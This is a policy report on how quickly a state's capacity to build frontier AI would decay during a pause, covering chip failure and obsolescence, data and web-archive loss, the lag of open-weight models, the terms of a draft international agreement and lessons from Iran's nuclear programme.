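The leading developers stopped using these designs because they could get better ones. A state without better chips could keep using them, but it would have to train for longer or train smaller models. Epoch found that, among all notable models and not only the largest, one design was still used for training 6.5 years after its release.

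### The dispute over accounting lives

Investors also argue about how long chips earn money. A company spreads the cost of equipment over the years it expects to use it. Buying $6 billion of chips therefore lowers its reported profit by $1 billion a year if it spreads the cost over six years, or $2 billion a year over three. Cloud companies commonly assume five or six years for AI chips, and critics think this makes the companies look more profitable than they are.

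Critics include Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), and Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against the American housing market before the 2008 crash. Nvidia replies that customers still buy chips too old for frontier training and use them to run finished models or for scientific computing. On this view, a six-year schedule can be reasonable even if a chip spends only its first year or two at the frontier.

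Kshirsagar argues in Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* that there are too few buyers for used chips. Nvidia's data centre sales exceed $115 billion a year, and the market for used chips has not grown to match. New generations arrive every 12–18 months and lower the price of old ones. Buyers also need power, cooling and staff to run the chips, and most companies that have these are trying to sell used chips themselves.

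The clearest evidence in Kshirsagar's favour was the price of renting an H100, which fell from over $8 an hour at its peak to $2.10 in December 2025. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reported in May that rental prices had risen by about 30% during the year, probably because of demand from Anthropic and OpenAI. This rise weakens the argument that old chips already earn little more than their running costs, although prices during a shortage don't show what the same chips will be worth after six years.

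At the depreciation rate that Cottier and colleagues derived from hardware progress, a chip keeps 52% of its value after two years and 20% after five. Writing it off evenly over six years leaves 67% and 17%. The six-year schedule would therefore overstate the value of newer chips, which make up most of a fast-growing company's stock, but be about right by the fifth year.

Most of this obsolescence matters little to a state that wants to keep the option of returning. A cloud company with a limited supply of electricity may have to scrap working chips because better ones could earn more from the same power. Goedecke's example is Nvidia's B100, which supposedly draws twice as much power as an A100 and does five times as much work. Replacing A100s with B100s would therefore provide 2.5 times the computing for the same electricity. A state that isn't buying new chips can keep its old ones for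 only the cost of running or storing them. The Summit supercomputer drew 13 megawatts, so at an assumed $80 per megawatt-hour its electricity would have cost about $9 million a year, which most governments could afford.

However, private companies own most AI chips, and they care about profit. Once frontier training stopped, they might sell their chips abroad or replace them with ones better suited to other work. A government that wanted to preserve the old stock would probably have to buy it or pay the owners to keep it.

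### A frozen stock in a growing world

If a state keeps a fixed number of chips while the world total grows by a factor G each year, its share after t years is

share(t) = share(0) / G^t

Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and that the world's stock tripled that year. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* put the latest annual growth in computing capacity at 2.6-fold. The table shows a state that starts with 10% of the world's stock and loses no chips to failure.

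| Growth of the world's stock | After one year | After two years | After three years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triples every year, as in 2025 | 3.3% | 1.1% | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| Grows 2.6-fold every year | 3.8% | 1.5% | 0.6% | 0.08% |
| Chipmakers sell the same amount every year | 6.2% | 4.5% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| Stops growing | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

At 2.6-fold growth, the share halves every 8.7 months, or every 7.9 months if 9% of the state's chips also fail each year.

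The sales growth assumed in the first two rows is unlikely to last five years. In May, Epoch expected spending on AI infrastructure to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during 2026, and it doubts that the leading developers can keep expanding their computing at the recent pace unless AI transforms the economy. But even if sales stopped growing, as the third row assumes, the state would lose more than half its share within two years.

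The sales estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* are also uncertain, most of them by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. They count chips on delivery, and installation takes time, so perhaps 12–16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running. Epoch doesn't subtract retired chips, because the total is growing so fast that old chips are a small share of it.

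Fast growth also means that most chips are young. If the stock grows 2.6-fold a year, about 85% of it is less than two years old. A state that had been buying at the same pace as everyone else would therefore have a fairly new fleet when it stopped. If its chips aged like Titan's, failures would peak two or three years after that.

A shrinking share is a handicap only if the state wants to catch up with its rivals, since it does not reduce what the chips can do.

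### Owned, rented and foreign-supplied chips

A state that could use its chips for ten years may lose them much sooner if someone else controls them. Chips in domestic data centres are the safest, even when AI developers rent them, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. If the United States gave up frontier AI, the two developers would presumably end their contracts and the cloud companies would find other customers. The American government could still regain the use of any chips in American data centres by paying for it or by passing a law to take them over.

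A buyer can get access to large amounts of computing power quickly if it pays enough. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of one data centre, with computing power equal to about 300,000 H100s, and part of another from a competitor, xAI. Epoch estimates the cost at up to $15 billion a year.

A state whose developers rent computing power abroad may have none left once the contracts end. To resume, it would have to compete with other customers for whatever was available, and few companies have much to offer. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. A single decision by a foreign government can cause this kind of loss, so a half-life is not a useful way to describe it.

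China is an example of a state that has the chips but not the supplier's support. The United States banned sales of the A100 and H100 to China in 2022. Nvidia then designed weaker versions that complied with the rules, and the US government banned those as well. Epoch AI dates the H800's legal sales from late 2022 to October 2023 and the H20's from February 2024 to April 2025. The US government later allowed H20 sales again. Each chip was on sale for about a year before it was banned, compared with the 3.9 years that a typical design stays at the frontier. The bans limited what China could add to its stock but did not disable the chips already there.

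In most countries, Nvidia usually replaces chips that fail under warranty, which normally lasts three years. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025) reports that Nvidia can't legally repair or replace restricted chips in China, where about a dozen small companies now do the work. The repair companies said a chip generally runs for two to five years before it needs repair, depending on how heavily it is used and how well it is maintained. One company charges $1,400–2,800 per repair, and another charges about 10% of the chip's original price.

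Together, two of these companies can repair up to 700 chips a month, or 8,400 a year. If 9% of chips failed each year and every failed chip was repairable, they could maintain about 93,000 chips. An Nvidia spokesperson called using restricted chips without approved support a "nonstarter", but the demand for repairs suggests that many Chinese owners disagree.

Independent repairs would help less if many chips had the same defect. Oak Ridge kept Titan running despite its faulty circuit boards because it could get thousands of replacements. A state under an export ban would have to repair the boards itself or take parts from other machines, which would shrink its fleet a little each time.

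Software is another weak point. Many of the storage failures in Meta's later job came from a bug in the drives' firmware, the built-in software that controls them, which left the drives unable to save new data. Customers can normally expect the manufacturer to fix such a bug, but a state under sanctions might have to fix it without the original code. Future chips may give suppliers more control. In 2025 members of Congress from both parties introduced bills to require a way to check the location of advanced chips after sale, and an agreement on frontier AI might add its own monitoring.

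A state that makes its own chips avoids most of these problems but may have to accept less computing power. Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips, has built a data centre in Inner Mongolia with its own processors. Epoch estimates that this data centre has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. That would be a serious handicap for a state competing at the frontier, but a state that had stopped might find a modest supply of domestic chips and spare parts more useful than a larger stock of foreign chips it could not maintain.

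### Buildings and grid connections

When the chips wear out or become too slow, the state can reuse the site for new ones. Goedecke puts land, power, cooling and similar items at about 30–50% of a data centre's cost. For a $35 billion site like New Carlisle, roughly $10–18 billion of the investment could still be used with new chips. Oak Ridge planned to dismantle its Summit supercomputer to make way for the next one.

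Newer chips tend to draw more power and give off more heat, so the state might have to rebuild the cooling and some of the wiring to house them in an existing data centre. It would also have to maintain the empty building and keep paying for a power supply it was not using. The grid connection may be harder to keep than the building, because a utility with other customers waiting has little reason to reserve a gigawatt for a data centre without chips.

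## Data, published methods and stored models

A state can keep its training data, code and model weights indefinitely, because they are files and copying a file costs almost nothing. Much of what it needs, such as web archives, research papers and open-weight models, is also stored on other people's computers around the world, and most of that would survive if the state lost all its own files.

Files can still lose value. Web pages change, text goes out of date and a stored model falls behind newer ones.

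### Keeping the files

Stored models and training data are small compared with the machines that use them. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on one ordinary hard drive. Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) assembled 29 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of English web text from 2013 to 2024 in *TiC-LM*. At about four bytes per token, that is roughly 120 terabytes, or six large drives. Images and video need far more space.

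If 2% of drives fail each year (an assumed figure), a state with a single copy of a file has an 18% chance of losing it within ten years. With three copies on separate drives that nobody checks, the chance of losing all of them is 0.18³, or about 0.6%. If someone checks the drives every month and replaces any that have failed, the state loses the file only when all three fail in the same month, and the chance of that over ten years is about one in two million.

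This calculation assumes that the drives fail independently. A fire, a faulty backup program, a lost encryption key or an order to delete the files could destroy every copy at once. Neglect is probably a bigger danger than hardware failure, especially since private companies hold most of the files and may see no reason to maintain an archive of work they have stopped.

### Web pages that disappear

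A state that saved storage space by keeping only the addresses of the web pages it used would lose much of the text within a decade. Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues (2024), in *When Online Content Disappears*, sampled nearly a million pages from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the web, and found that 38% of those captured in 2013 were gone by October 2023. That is a loss of about 4.5% a year, or a half-life of 15 years. Pages disappear faster at first, and 8% of those from 2023 were gone within about six months.

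Academic web pages don't seem to last as long. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) used 15 crawls of German university websites, made between 2013 and 2021, to estimate that about 27% of web addresses turn over each year, a half-life of 2.2 years. Some of the pages had presumably just moved.

*RefinedGAW* (2026), which describes a dataset of German academic web pages, reports that an August 2026 attempt to download a sample of the dataset's sources again recovered 36% of the ordinary web pages and 40% of the PDFs. Only 56% of the recovered PDFs were identical to the archived files. The download program respected sites' restrictions and limited its retries, so a more persistent one might have recovered more.

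A state that has saved the text of a web page still has it after the page disappears, so it may hold material that a newcomer could no longer collect.

### Withdrawn permission

Some sites stay online but restrict copying by AI developers. They usually do this with robots.txt, a file that lists which pages crawlers (programs that copy web pages) may visit. Developers can choose whether to obey it.

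*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) audited 14,000 web domains behind three public training datasets. It counted text as restricted if its site completely barred at least one crawler belonging to an AI developer or a web archive. Between April 2023 and April 2024, the restricted share rose from about 1% to 5–7%. Among the largest and best-maintained sites, it rose from under 3% to 20–33%. Many more sites, with 45–55% of the text, restricted crawling in their terms of service, but most crawlers ignore those terms.

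These figures imply that developers lost permission to use 4–6% of the text in a year, and about 18–31% of the text from the most important sites. The rate was unusually high because OpenAI and Google had just introduced crawlers that sites could block by name. Longpre and colleagues forecast that the restricted share of the full datasets would rise by only another 2–4 percentage points by April 2025.

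Later studies count sites instead of text, so their figures don't continue the same trend. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) found that 10.6% of the million most visited sites blocked OpenAI's training crawler. The figure was 25.2% for the top thousand sites and 55% for news outlets with a strong record of factual reporting.

Ordinary sites are much more open. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) checked 3.4 million sites in five European countries in October 2026 and found that the share opting out of AI training ranged from 0.7% in Germany to 3.8% in the Czech Republic. These figures somewhat understate the true share, because the sites came from Common Crawl's records, which leave out sites that block its crawler.

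In the Czech Republic, 78% of the opt-outs came from the default settings of website platforms and hosting companies, so one company can withdraw or restore permission for thousands of sites at once.

A site's withdrawal from crawling does not remove existing copies of its pages. *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, a 2025 study, examined an image-and-text dataset built from Common Crawl, which obeys robots.txt. It still found 353,000 robots.txt files that named Common Crawl's crawler, which it attributes to owners adding the restriction after Common Crawl had archived their pages. In FineWeb-Edu, a dataset of educational web text, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that more than 20% of the text collected before 2024 came from domains that were blocking Common Crawl from those same pages by August 2025.

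An old archive could therefore become more valuable as sites close. Whether the state may use it depends on the law. European Union law lets developers mine text they can lawfully access unless the owner has reserved that right. Unlike a company, a state can change its own laws.

The open web is still useful for training despite restrictions. In the broader FineWeb dataset, the share of text that scored well for educational quality rose from 8.3% on average before 2022 to 9.7% since then, according to Bouchaud and Ramaciotti. But text from news outlets with a strong factual record fell from 0.46% of the dataset's 2020 release to 0.26% of its 2025 release.

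### Text that goes out of date

Stored text becomes outdated as the world changes. Researchers measure this by testing models on text from a different period than their training text. In *Mind the Gap* (2021), models became steadily worse at predicting text from 2018 and 2019 as their training text got older. *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models* (2023) reports a roughly linear decline, in which a model loses about the same amount of performance each year. A half-life doesn't describe this pattern, because it assumes that a model loses the same share of its remaining performance each year.

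The best estimate of the yearly loss comes from *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023). The researchers trained four versions of a 1.5-billion-weight model on web text up to 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. They then fine-tuned each version (trained it briefly on examples of a particular task) and tested it on five tasks involving news, tweets and science.

Each year between the main training text and the test lowered the score by 0.41 points on average, compared with 2.84 points for each year between the fine-tuning examples and the test. Fresh fine-tuning examples did not make up for old training text, but the remaining loss was small. At 0.41 points a year, ten-year-old text would lower the score by about four points. The effect of old training text almost disappeared in a model with 20 million weights, so it may be larger in frontier models, which are far bigger than the models tested.

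Predicting the news is a harder test. Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, generated 31,510 questions from daily news articles published between 2020 and 2024. Over that period, the models' average performance fell by 21.55% on true-or-false questions and 11.33% on multiple-choice questions, or roughly 4% and 2% a year. Some of this decline occurred because the models had read about many of the earlier events during training but had to predict the later ones, so it doesn't all reflect staleness. Letting them look up recent articles improved their answers, but performance still declined over time.

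How fast text ages depends on the subject. Li and colleagues found that older web text made models worse at answering questions from Stack Overflow, a site for programmers, and at predicting the documentation of PyTorch, a software library widely used to train AI models. For mathematics, the most useful text came from before February 2016.

If the state only wants to regain its old level of AI, the age of its training data matters little, because it can train a similar model on the text it used for its last one. The new model would lack information about recent events and software, but the state could add newer text or let the model search for it.

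### Data that stops arriving

Some data is produced only while a developer is active. Users rate or correct a model's answers, and developers pay experts to write training tasks that a program can grade. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that companies with closed models may gain an advantage over open-weight developers by training directly on user feedback. A state that gives up frontier AI can keep its old records but receives no new ones unless it continues to offer its existing models to the public.

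Nobody seems to have measured how fast this data loses value. The rate probably depends on how strong a model the state wants to train. Feedback on a model's answers mostly concerns that model's mistakes, and a stronger model makes different ones. A graded task is useful only while the model sometimes fails it, because a model that always succeeds learns nothing more from it.

If a state rebuilt a model at its old level, the model would make many of the same mistakes, so the state's old feedback and tasks should still help. To match a newer frontier, the state would need harder tasks, people to write them and users to try the results. Some tasks run inside copies of websites or other programs, which the state would have to keep working.

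### Published methods

Published papers are hard to lose because universities, companies and individual researchers all keep copies. Even when an archive closes, its contents may survive elsewhere. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure* (2026) identified 824 dead research repositories and found snapshots of 680 of them, or 83%, in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. (A snapshot of a site doesn't guarantee that every paper on it survived.)

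Code needs more care because a program written for one release of the PyTorch library may not run on another. Li and colleagues list 11 major releases of PyTorch between 2021 and 2024, or about one every four months. A state should therefore store the libraries its programs use along with the programs themselves.

The stock of public methods also keeps growing after the state gives up frontier AI, as long as other countries continue their research. But the leading companies publish less than they used to. OpenAI described the size and training data of GPT-3 in 2020, then withheld both for GPT-4 in 2023. In the data for one model comparison, Epoch AI estimates how much computation went into the open-weight models DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, but gives no figure for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5.

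Open-weight developers also withhold part of their training recipes. According to an analysis in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none of 16 notable open releases included a full account of the training data. A Swiss public consortium did release the weights, data and training code of its national model, so at least one complete recipe is available.

Using a published training method still takes computing power, as well as know-how that papers leave out. Repeating Meta's Llama 3 405B training run, for example, would require engineers who could handle hundreds of interruptions, as well as thousands of chips.

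### What a state can do with stored weights

The simplest use of stored weights is to run the model. With the right software and enough chips, the model will work as it did when the state stored it. The state could use it for public services or, as the TasteVal results suggest, for some of the experimental work of building a successor model.

The state could also adapt the model by fine-tuning it for a particular job or continuing its training on newer text. A model trained only on new text tends to get worse on older material. Li and colleagues reduced this problem by mixing equal amounts of old and new text and gradually making smaller changes to the weights. In their main experiment, they updated a model with 3 billion weights on 114 monthly web archives in order. On general web text, the updated model nearly matched a series of seven models trained from scratch about two years apart.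 The whole series took 2.6 times as much computation.

A state that returns only once might save less by updating a model, because it would avoid one new training run instead of several. The updated model processed 440 billion tokens in all, twice as many as the last model in the series. It also scored slightly lower on a set of general tests, 49.3 against 50.6. Updating may be most useful to a state that is allowed to keep a model current throughout its absence.

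A third option is to use a stored model to produce training data for a new one. The old model writes explanations, solutions or programs, the developers discard the bad ones, and the new model trains on the rest. This replaces some of the work of human experts. The new model will probably inherit some of the old model's errors. It can most easily surpass the old model in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers.

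These uses need not stop at the state's own models. It can download other developers' open-weight models, although some licences restrict their use.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models used to be much weaker than closed ones, which users can access only through the developer's service. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* combines four tests into one score and sets the best result of each period at 100. Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from 2023, scored 39.9, while OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. By December 2024, the open-weight DeepSeek V3 was within two points of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

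Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the leading model between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent date when the leading model was not clearly better. The average gap in Epoch's capability index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. The four-month lag is shorter than that partly because Epoch counts a statistical tie as catching up. When Epoch required the open model to score strictly higher, the lag grew to six months.

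*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index and measured the lag from the date a closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag had been 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November. It grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears, so a figure from a single date can be misleading.

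Other comparisons give longer lags for some abilities. Mozilla compared the length of the tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* separates public tests from private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance.

| Comparison | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|
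| Epoch AI, average from January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, same period, stricter test | 6 months |
| Mozilla, length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Barry, cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | 8–10 months |
| Raschka, best model, 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
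| Raschka, best American model, 3 December 2026 | 6 months |

The private tests suggest that the usual figures are too low. Developers can tune their models to public tests, and Epoch thinks that open-weight developers may do this more aggressively. All the comparisons also leave out models that the leading companies have not released.

Even so, a lag of three to ten months is short compared with the time a state might spend away from frontier AI. If a state stopped at the frontier while others continued, anyone could probably download a model as good as its last one within a year. After that, its own archive would be useful mainly for specialised models, private data and records of how it trained them.

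A state that returned after five years could therefore start with a model less than a year behind the frontier, if open releases had continued at the same pace. It would not have to repeat all the work it had missed, but it would still need researchers and chips to build a better model.

### If open releases ended

Developers could decide for commercial reasons to stop releasing weights, or governments could make them stop. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. At about the same time, a major American laboratory resumed releasing open weights.

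The lag depends heavily on a few developers, most of them Chinese. If Kimi K3.1 Pro and the other Chinese models had been unavailable on 3 December, the lag on Raschka's measure would have been 177 days instead of 93, based on Amazon's Ergo. A ban in the United States alone would have left the lag at 93 days.

If all open releases ended while closed development continued, the lag would grow by a month every month. A state that began four months behind would be 28 months behind after two years and more than five years behind after five. It could still learn from published papers, but it would have to train any better model itself or rent one from abroad.

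If frontier development stopped everywhere, the end of open releases would matter much less, because the leading models would no longer be improving. A state that wanted only its old level of capability would also lose little, as long as it had kept suitable weights. Nobody can recall copies already downloaded, so a state worried about losing access could save the best open models, and the software that runs them, while they are still available.

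## How the terms of an agreement speed up or slow the losses

An agreement on frontier AI might let a state run its old models, train small ones and replace worn-out chips, or it might forbid all three. These terms affect how quickly researchers get out of practice, how long the chips last and whether anyone has a reason to look after the state's files.

### A strict agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) set out a strict agreement, article by article, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The agreement is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until it is safe to do so, which they think could take decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement and check each other's compliance. No government has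 adopted it, and Scher and colleagues call many of its numbers guesses.

The draft measures training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. A developer could use up to 10^22 operations without approval. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a training run would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors and could use only methods on an approved list. Larger runs would be illegal, except for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Training DeepSeek-V3 in 2024 took about three times the 10^24 maximum. Developers could keep running the models they already had, but could use no more than 10^23 operations to modify one.

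Any chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days, and inspectors would monitor its use there.

| Input | Lost at once | Left to erode | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Frontier research jobs | Numbers and skill | Work on narrow applications |
| Chips | Large training runs | Little, because owners can replace them | Running existing models |
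| Know-how | Practice on large runs, teaching of banned methods | Tacit knowledge | Code and experiment logs |
| Data | Use in large training runs | Freshness | Archives, feedback from users of existing models |
| Published methods | New papers on banned subjects | Code that depends on old software | Existing papers |
| Stored models | Large modifications | Knowledge of recent events | Weights and the right to run them |

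Chips would hold up best. Owners could replace ageing ones, although the United States and China could cap production to prevent stockpiling. The draft agreement also bans research on better chips, so existing ones would become obsolete more slowly. Repairs might be harder, because a broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction, and its owner would need permission to salvage the parts.

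The chips would also remain powerful enough to break the rules. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to perform 10^24 operations. By the same arithmetic, 100,000 would need less than three hours. Inspectors could slow a state's return by replacing the fast cables between chips with slow ones, since training needs much more communication between chips than running a finished model. If inspectors could not verify what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

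A state that left the agreement lawfully would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over its clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable. It could keep its chips and return to frontier AI only if the members lifted the limits together or if it broke the agreement. The draft would let other members respond to a breach with sanctions, cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes.

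### A ban on research

The draft bans or closely monitors research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. Members could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish banned work. The ban on teaching would make it hard for experienced researchers to pass on what they knew, even if they stayed in the country.

The research ban would put people out of practice much more than the limits on computing would. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that about half the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, or around 10^21 operations. Work on that scale would fall well below the draft's lowest limit.

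Scher informally estimates that a ban would reduce total effort on frontier AI research to about 1–10% of its earlier level, because the research would be illegal and probably stigmatised, and investors would withdraw. Scher calls the figure speculative and says it depends on whether people believe governments will enforce the ban.

The estimate describes activity, so it doesn't mean that 90–99% of the ability would disappear. But the remaining activity would do little to keep a law-abiding state's researchers in practice, because much of it would presumably be secret or in other countries.

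A worldwide ban would also slow public progress, so the state's old methods would stay current for longer, but it would have to rely more on its own records for anything it forgot. At the recent pace of public progress, a state that forgot methods worth a fivefold saving in computation could replace them with public ones after about 1.4 years. If progress slowed in proportion to research effort, this would take 14 years at 10% of the earlier effort and 140 years at 1%. Progress might not slow in exact proportion, since the researchers who carried on could be unusually able or could lack the chips to test their ideas.

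### Researchers who move outside the agreement

The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the draft, worries that researchers would move to countries that had not joined. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to frontier development. A few departures could therefore make a large difference to a country with a small programme.

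The draft tries to prevent this by barring researchers from member states from helping with banned research anywhere, and the MIRI team says that anyone who moves abroad to do it should risk arrest. Inspectors could interview former frontier researchers and monitor where they work. The MIRI team also wants governments to discourage people with sensitive knowledge from travelling to hostile states, though the draft's listed measures do not include a general ban on emigration.

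It also proposes paying former AI developers to do safer research, which would make them more expensive for other countries to hire. A precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, set up in 1994 to give former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work.

These measures might keep emigration near its ordinary rate of about 2% a year, even after the frontier jobs had gone. They would also preserve skill if researchers moved to a field such as medical AI, where they would still train models and interpret experiments, but not if they moved to an unrelated field. Funded research would therefore keep talent away from outsiders, as the partners want, but would also make it easier for the state to resume frontier development.

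Some researchers might move to another member state. The draft would have members offer asylum to people who report violations, and to their families. Governments could also recruit a partner's experts openly, as the United States did in 1992 when it offered up to 750 visas to former Soviet scientists with weapons or other high-technology expertise.

The MIRI team expects chips outside the agreement to wear out and become obsolete if members refuse to sell replacements. But at the failure rates seen in large clusters, the chips would take many years to wear out, so most would still work for a researcher who moved there soon after the agreement began.

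### Deliberate upkeep

Ward-Jackson and McBride's plan for European "AI latency" takes almost the opposite approach. Most of its five elements would slow a particular kind of loss.

The main way to slow the losses would be a permanent laboratory that distils, fine-tunes and repeatedly adapts open-weight models. Distilling means training a smaller model on a larger one's output. Ward-Jackson and McBride point to Singapore's SEA-LION programme, which has built models on the American Llama and the Chinese Qwen. Such a laboratory would preserve tacit knowledge because people would keep doing the work, but it would not give them practice with the largest training runs.

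Shared computing and specialised datasets in Europe would preserve chips and data, and protect against a foreign supplier cutting off access. Training people in every stage of the work, from data engineering to safety, would make the workforce less vulnerable to a few people leaving.

The plan would also have governments buy some open-source AI and practise switching between suppliers. Their staff would learn to replace a model quickly, but would learn little about training one. The participating countries would also agree in advance on what counts as a crisis, much as NATO's Article 5 commits its members to collective defence. An agreed trigger could prevent months of argument before rebuilding began, but it would not preserve talent, chips, know-how or data.

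Ward-Jackson and McBride don't estimate how long a crisis programme would take to produce a model. They also assume the participating countries would be free to train one, whereas building a large model in a crisis would violate the MIRI draft.

The draft would allow some peacetime upkeep. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token of text. Updating a 3-billion-weight model on 440 billion tokens, as Li and colleagues did, takes about 8 × 10^21 operations, which is below the level that needs approval. For a model with a trillion weights, the limit of 10^23 operations would allow an update on about 17 billion tokens, less than a tenth of an average month's web text in the same archive. The allowance would be larger for a model that uses only some of its weights for each token. Engineers could therefore practise freely on small models but could not keep a very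 large one up to date.

### What Iran kept

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran limited the country's equipment and material but left its nuclear experts in work. Iran reduced its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,000. It could keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, at a level far below weapons grade. But its engineers still knew how to build and run centrifuges, and the deal let them continue some research on better ones.

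American officials regularly estimated Iran's breakout time, which covers only the uranium for one bomb. Building a usable weapon would take longer.

| Period | American officials' estimate |
|---|---|
| Before the deal | 2–3 months |
| While the limits applied | About 12 months |
| Early 2023, after the deal had broken down | About 12 days |

The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. Within five years of the American withdrawal, Iran's breakout time was much shorter than before the deal. Iran had reinstalled old equipment, built more advanced centrifuges, and enriched some of its uranium to 60%, most of the way to weapons grade. Any know-how Iran lost under the deal did not prevent a rapid recovery.

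Israeli and American attacks in 2025 and 2026 then did far more damage to the equipment than the deal had. Ynetnews' *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reports that the main nuclear sites were badly damaged, but that experts think the stock of enriched uranium survived. In February the UN inspectorate, the IAEA, estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60%. Further enrichment, which could take only weeks, would make this enough for nine or ten bombs.

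The location of the uranium is less certain. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, thinks 265–287 kilograms may be buried at Isfahan and up to 80 kilograms may be at Fordo, with the rest probably at Natanz. Nobody has confirmed the Fordo figure. American intelligence agencies reportedly believe Iranian staff can still reach the material at Isfahan through a narrow opening.

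In Ynetnews' *There's no single component that, if destroyed, would make Iran's nuclear program* (2026), former Israeli and other officials reach a similar conclusion about the programme's other parts, saying that Iran still has advanced centrifuges and the expertise to rebuild. In September, Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) reported that a new study had raised alarm about another site, Pickaxe Mountain.

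Any current breakout estimate would be unreliable because outsiders don't know how many centrifuges still work or whether Iran has moved its uranium. Murphy (2026), in *IAEA calls on Iran to 're-engage' as West pressures it with resolution*, reported in June that Iran still had not told the IAEA what had happened to the bombed sites or the material stored there. The attacks probably lengthened Iran's breakout time but left inspectors less able to measure it.

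The closest AI counterpart to the 2015 Iran deal would be an agreement that capped a state's chips but let its researchers keep working on smaller models. Iran's recovery suggests that such a state could return to frontier AI quickly once it had enough chips again. The MIRI draft would instead leave most chips in place and stop the research. Iran kept an enrichment programme running throughout the deal, and its government wanted to keep it, so its experience is weak evidence of how much know-how would survive a ban on the work itself.

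### What would make the decision hard to reverse

In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, the political scientist Nick Ritchie treats a weapons programme as a system of materials, skills, institutions and shared beliefs about what the weapons are for. The system lasts only while people keep paying for it, training recruits and persuading politicians that it matters. Disarmament becomes harder to reverse as the connections between these parts break, and much harder when the parts disappear.

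Ritchie distinguishes between weak and strong decline. In weak decline, a country stops making something but keeps everything it needs to start again. In strong decline, it has destroyed the materials or lost the people who knew how to use them, and would have to reinvent much of the technology.

A country can move from weak to strong decline even when it plans not to. After the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, its government required the weapons laboratories to be able to test again within two to three years. The laboratories held exercises and kept a list of retired staff to call on. Yet in 2016 a former associate director of Los Alamos wrote that there was "essentially no test readiness" and that the process would have to be reinvented. A state with a detailed plan to resume frontier AI could also overestimate its readiness if nobody had tried to carry out the plan.

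Under the MIRI draft, frontier AI would begin in weak decline. The chips would still be working, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could survive by continuing to offer their old models. Their engineers would keep some skill in running large clusters, but research skills would fade. Public attitudes might change if people came to see frontier research as a serious crime. After several decades, a state might have plenty of chips but nobody who had ever trained a frontier model.

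Ritchie's account fits AI less well when it comes to files. South Africa could shred its bomb designs, but copies of published papers and open-weight models would survive after a state gave up frontier AI, and a stored model could preserve some of the know-how. A strong decline in the state's AI capability would therefore depend mainly on losing chips and people.

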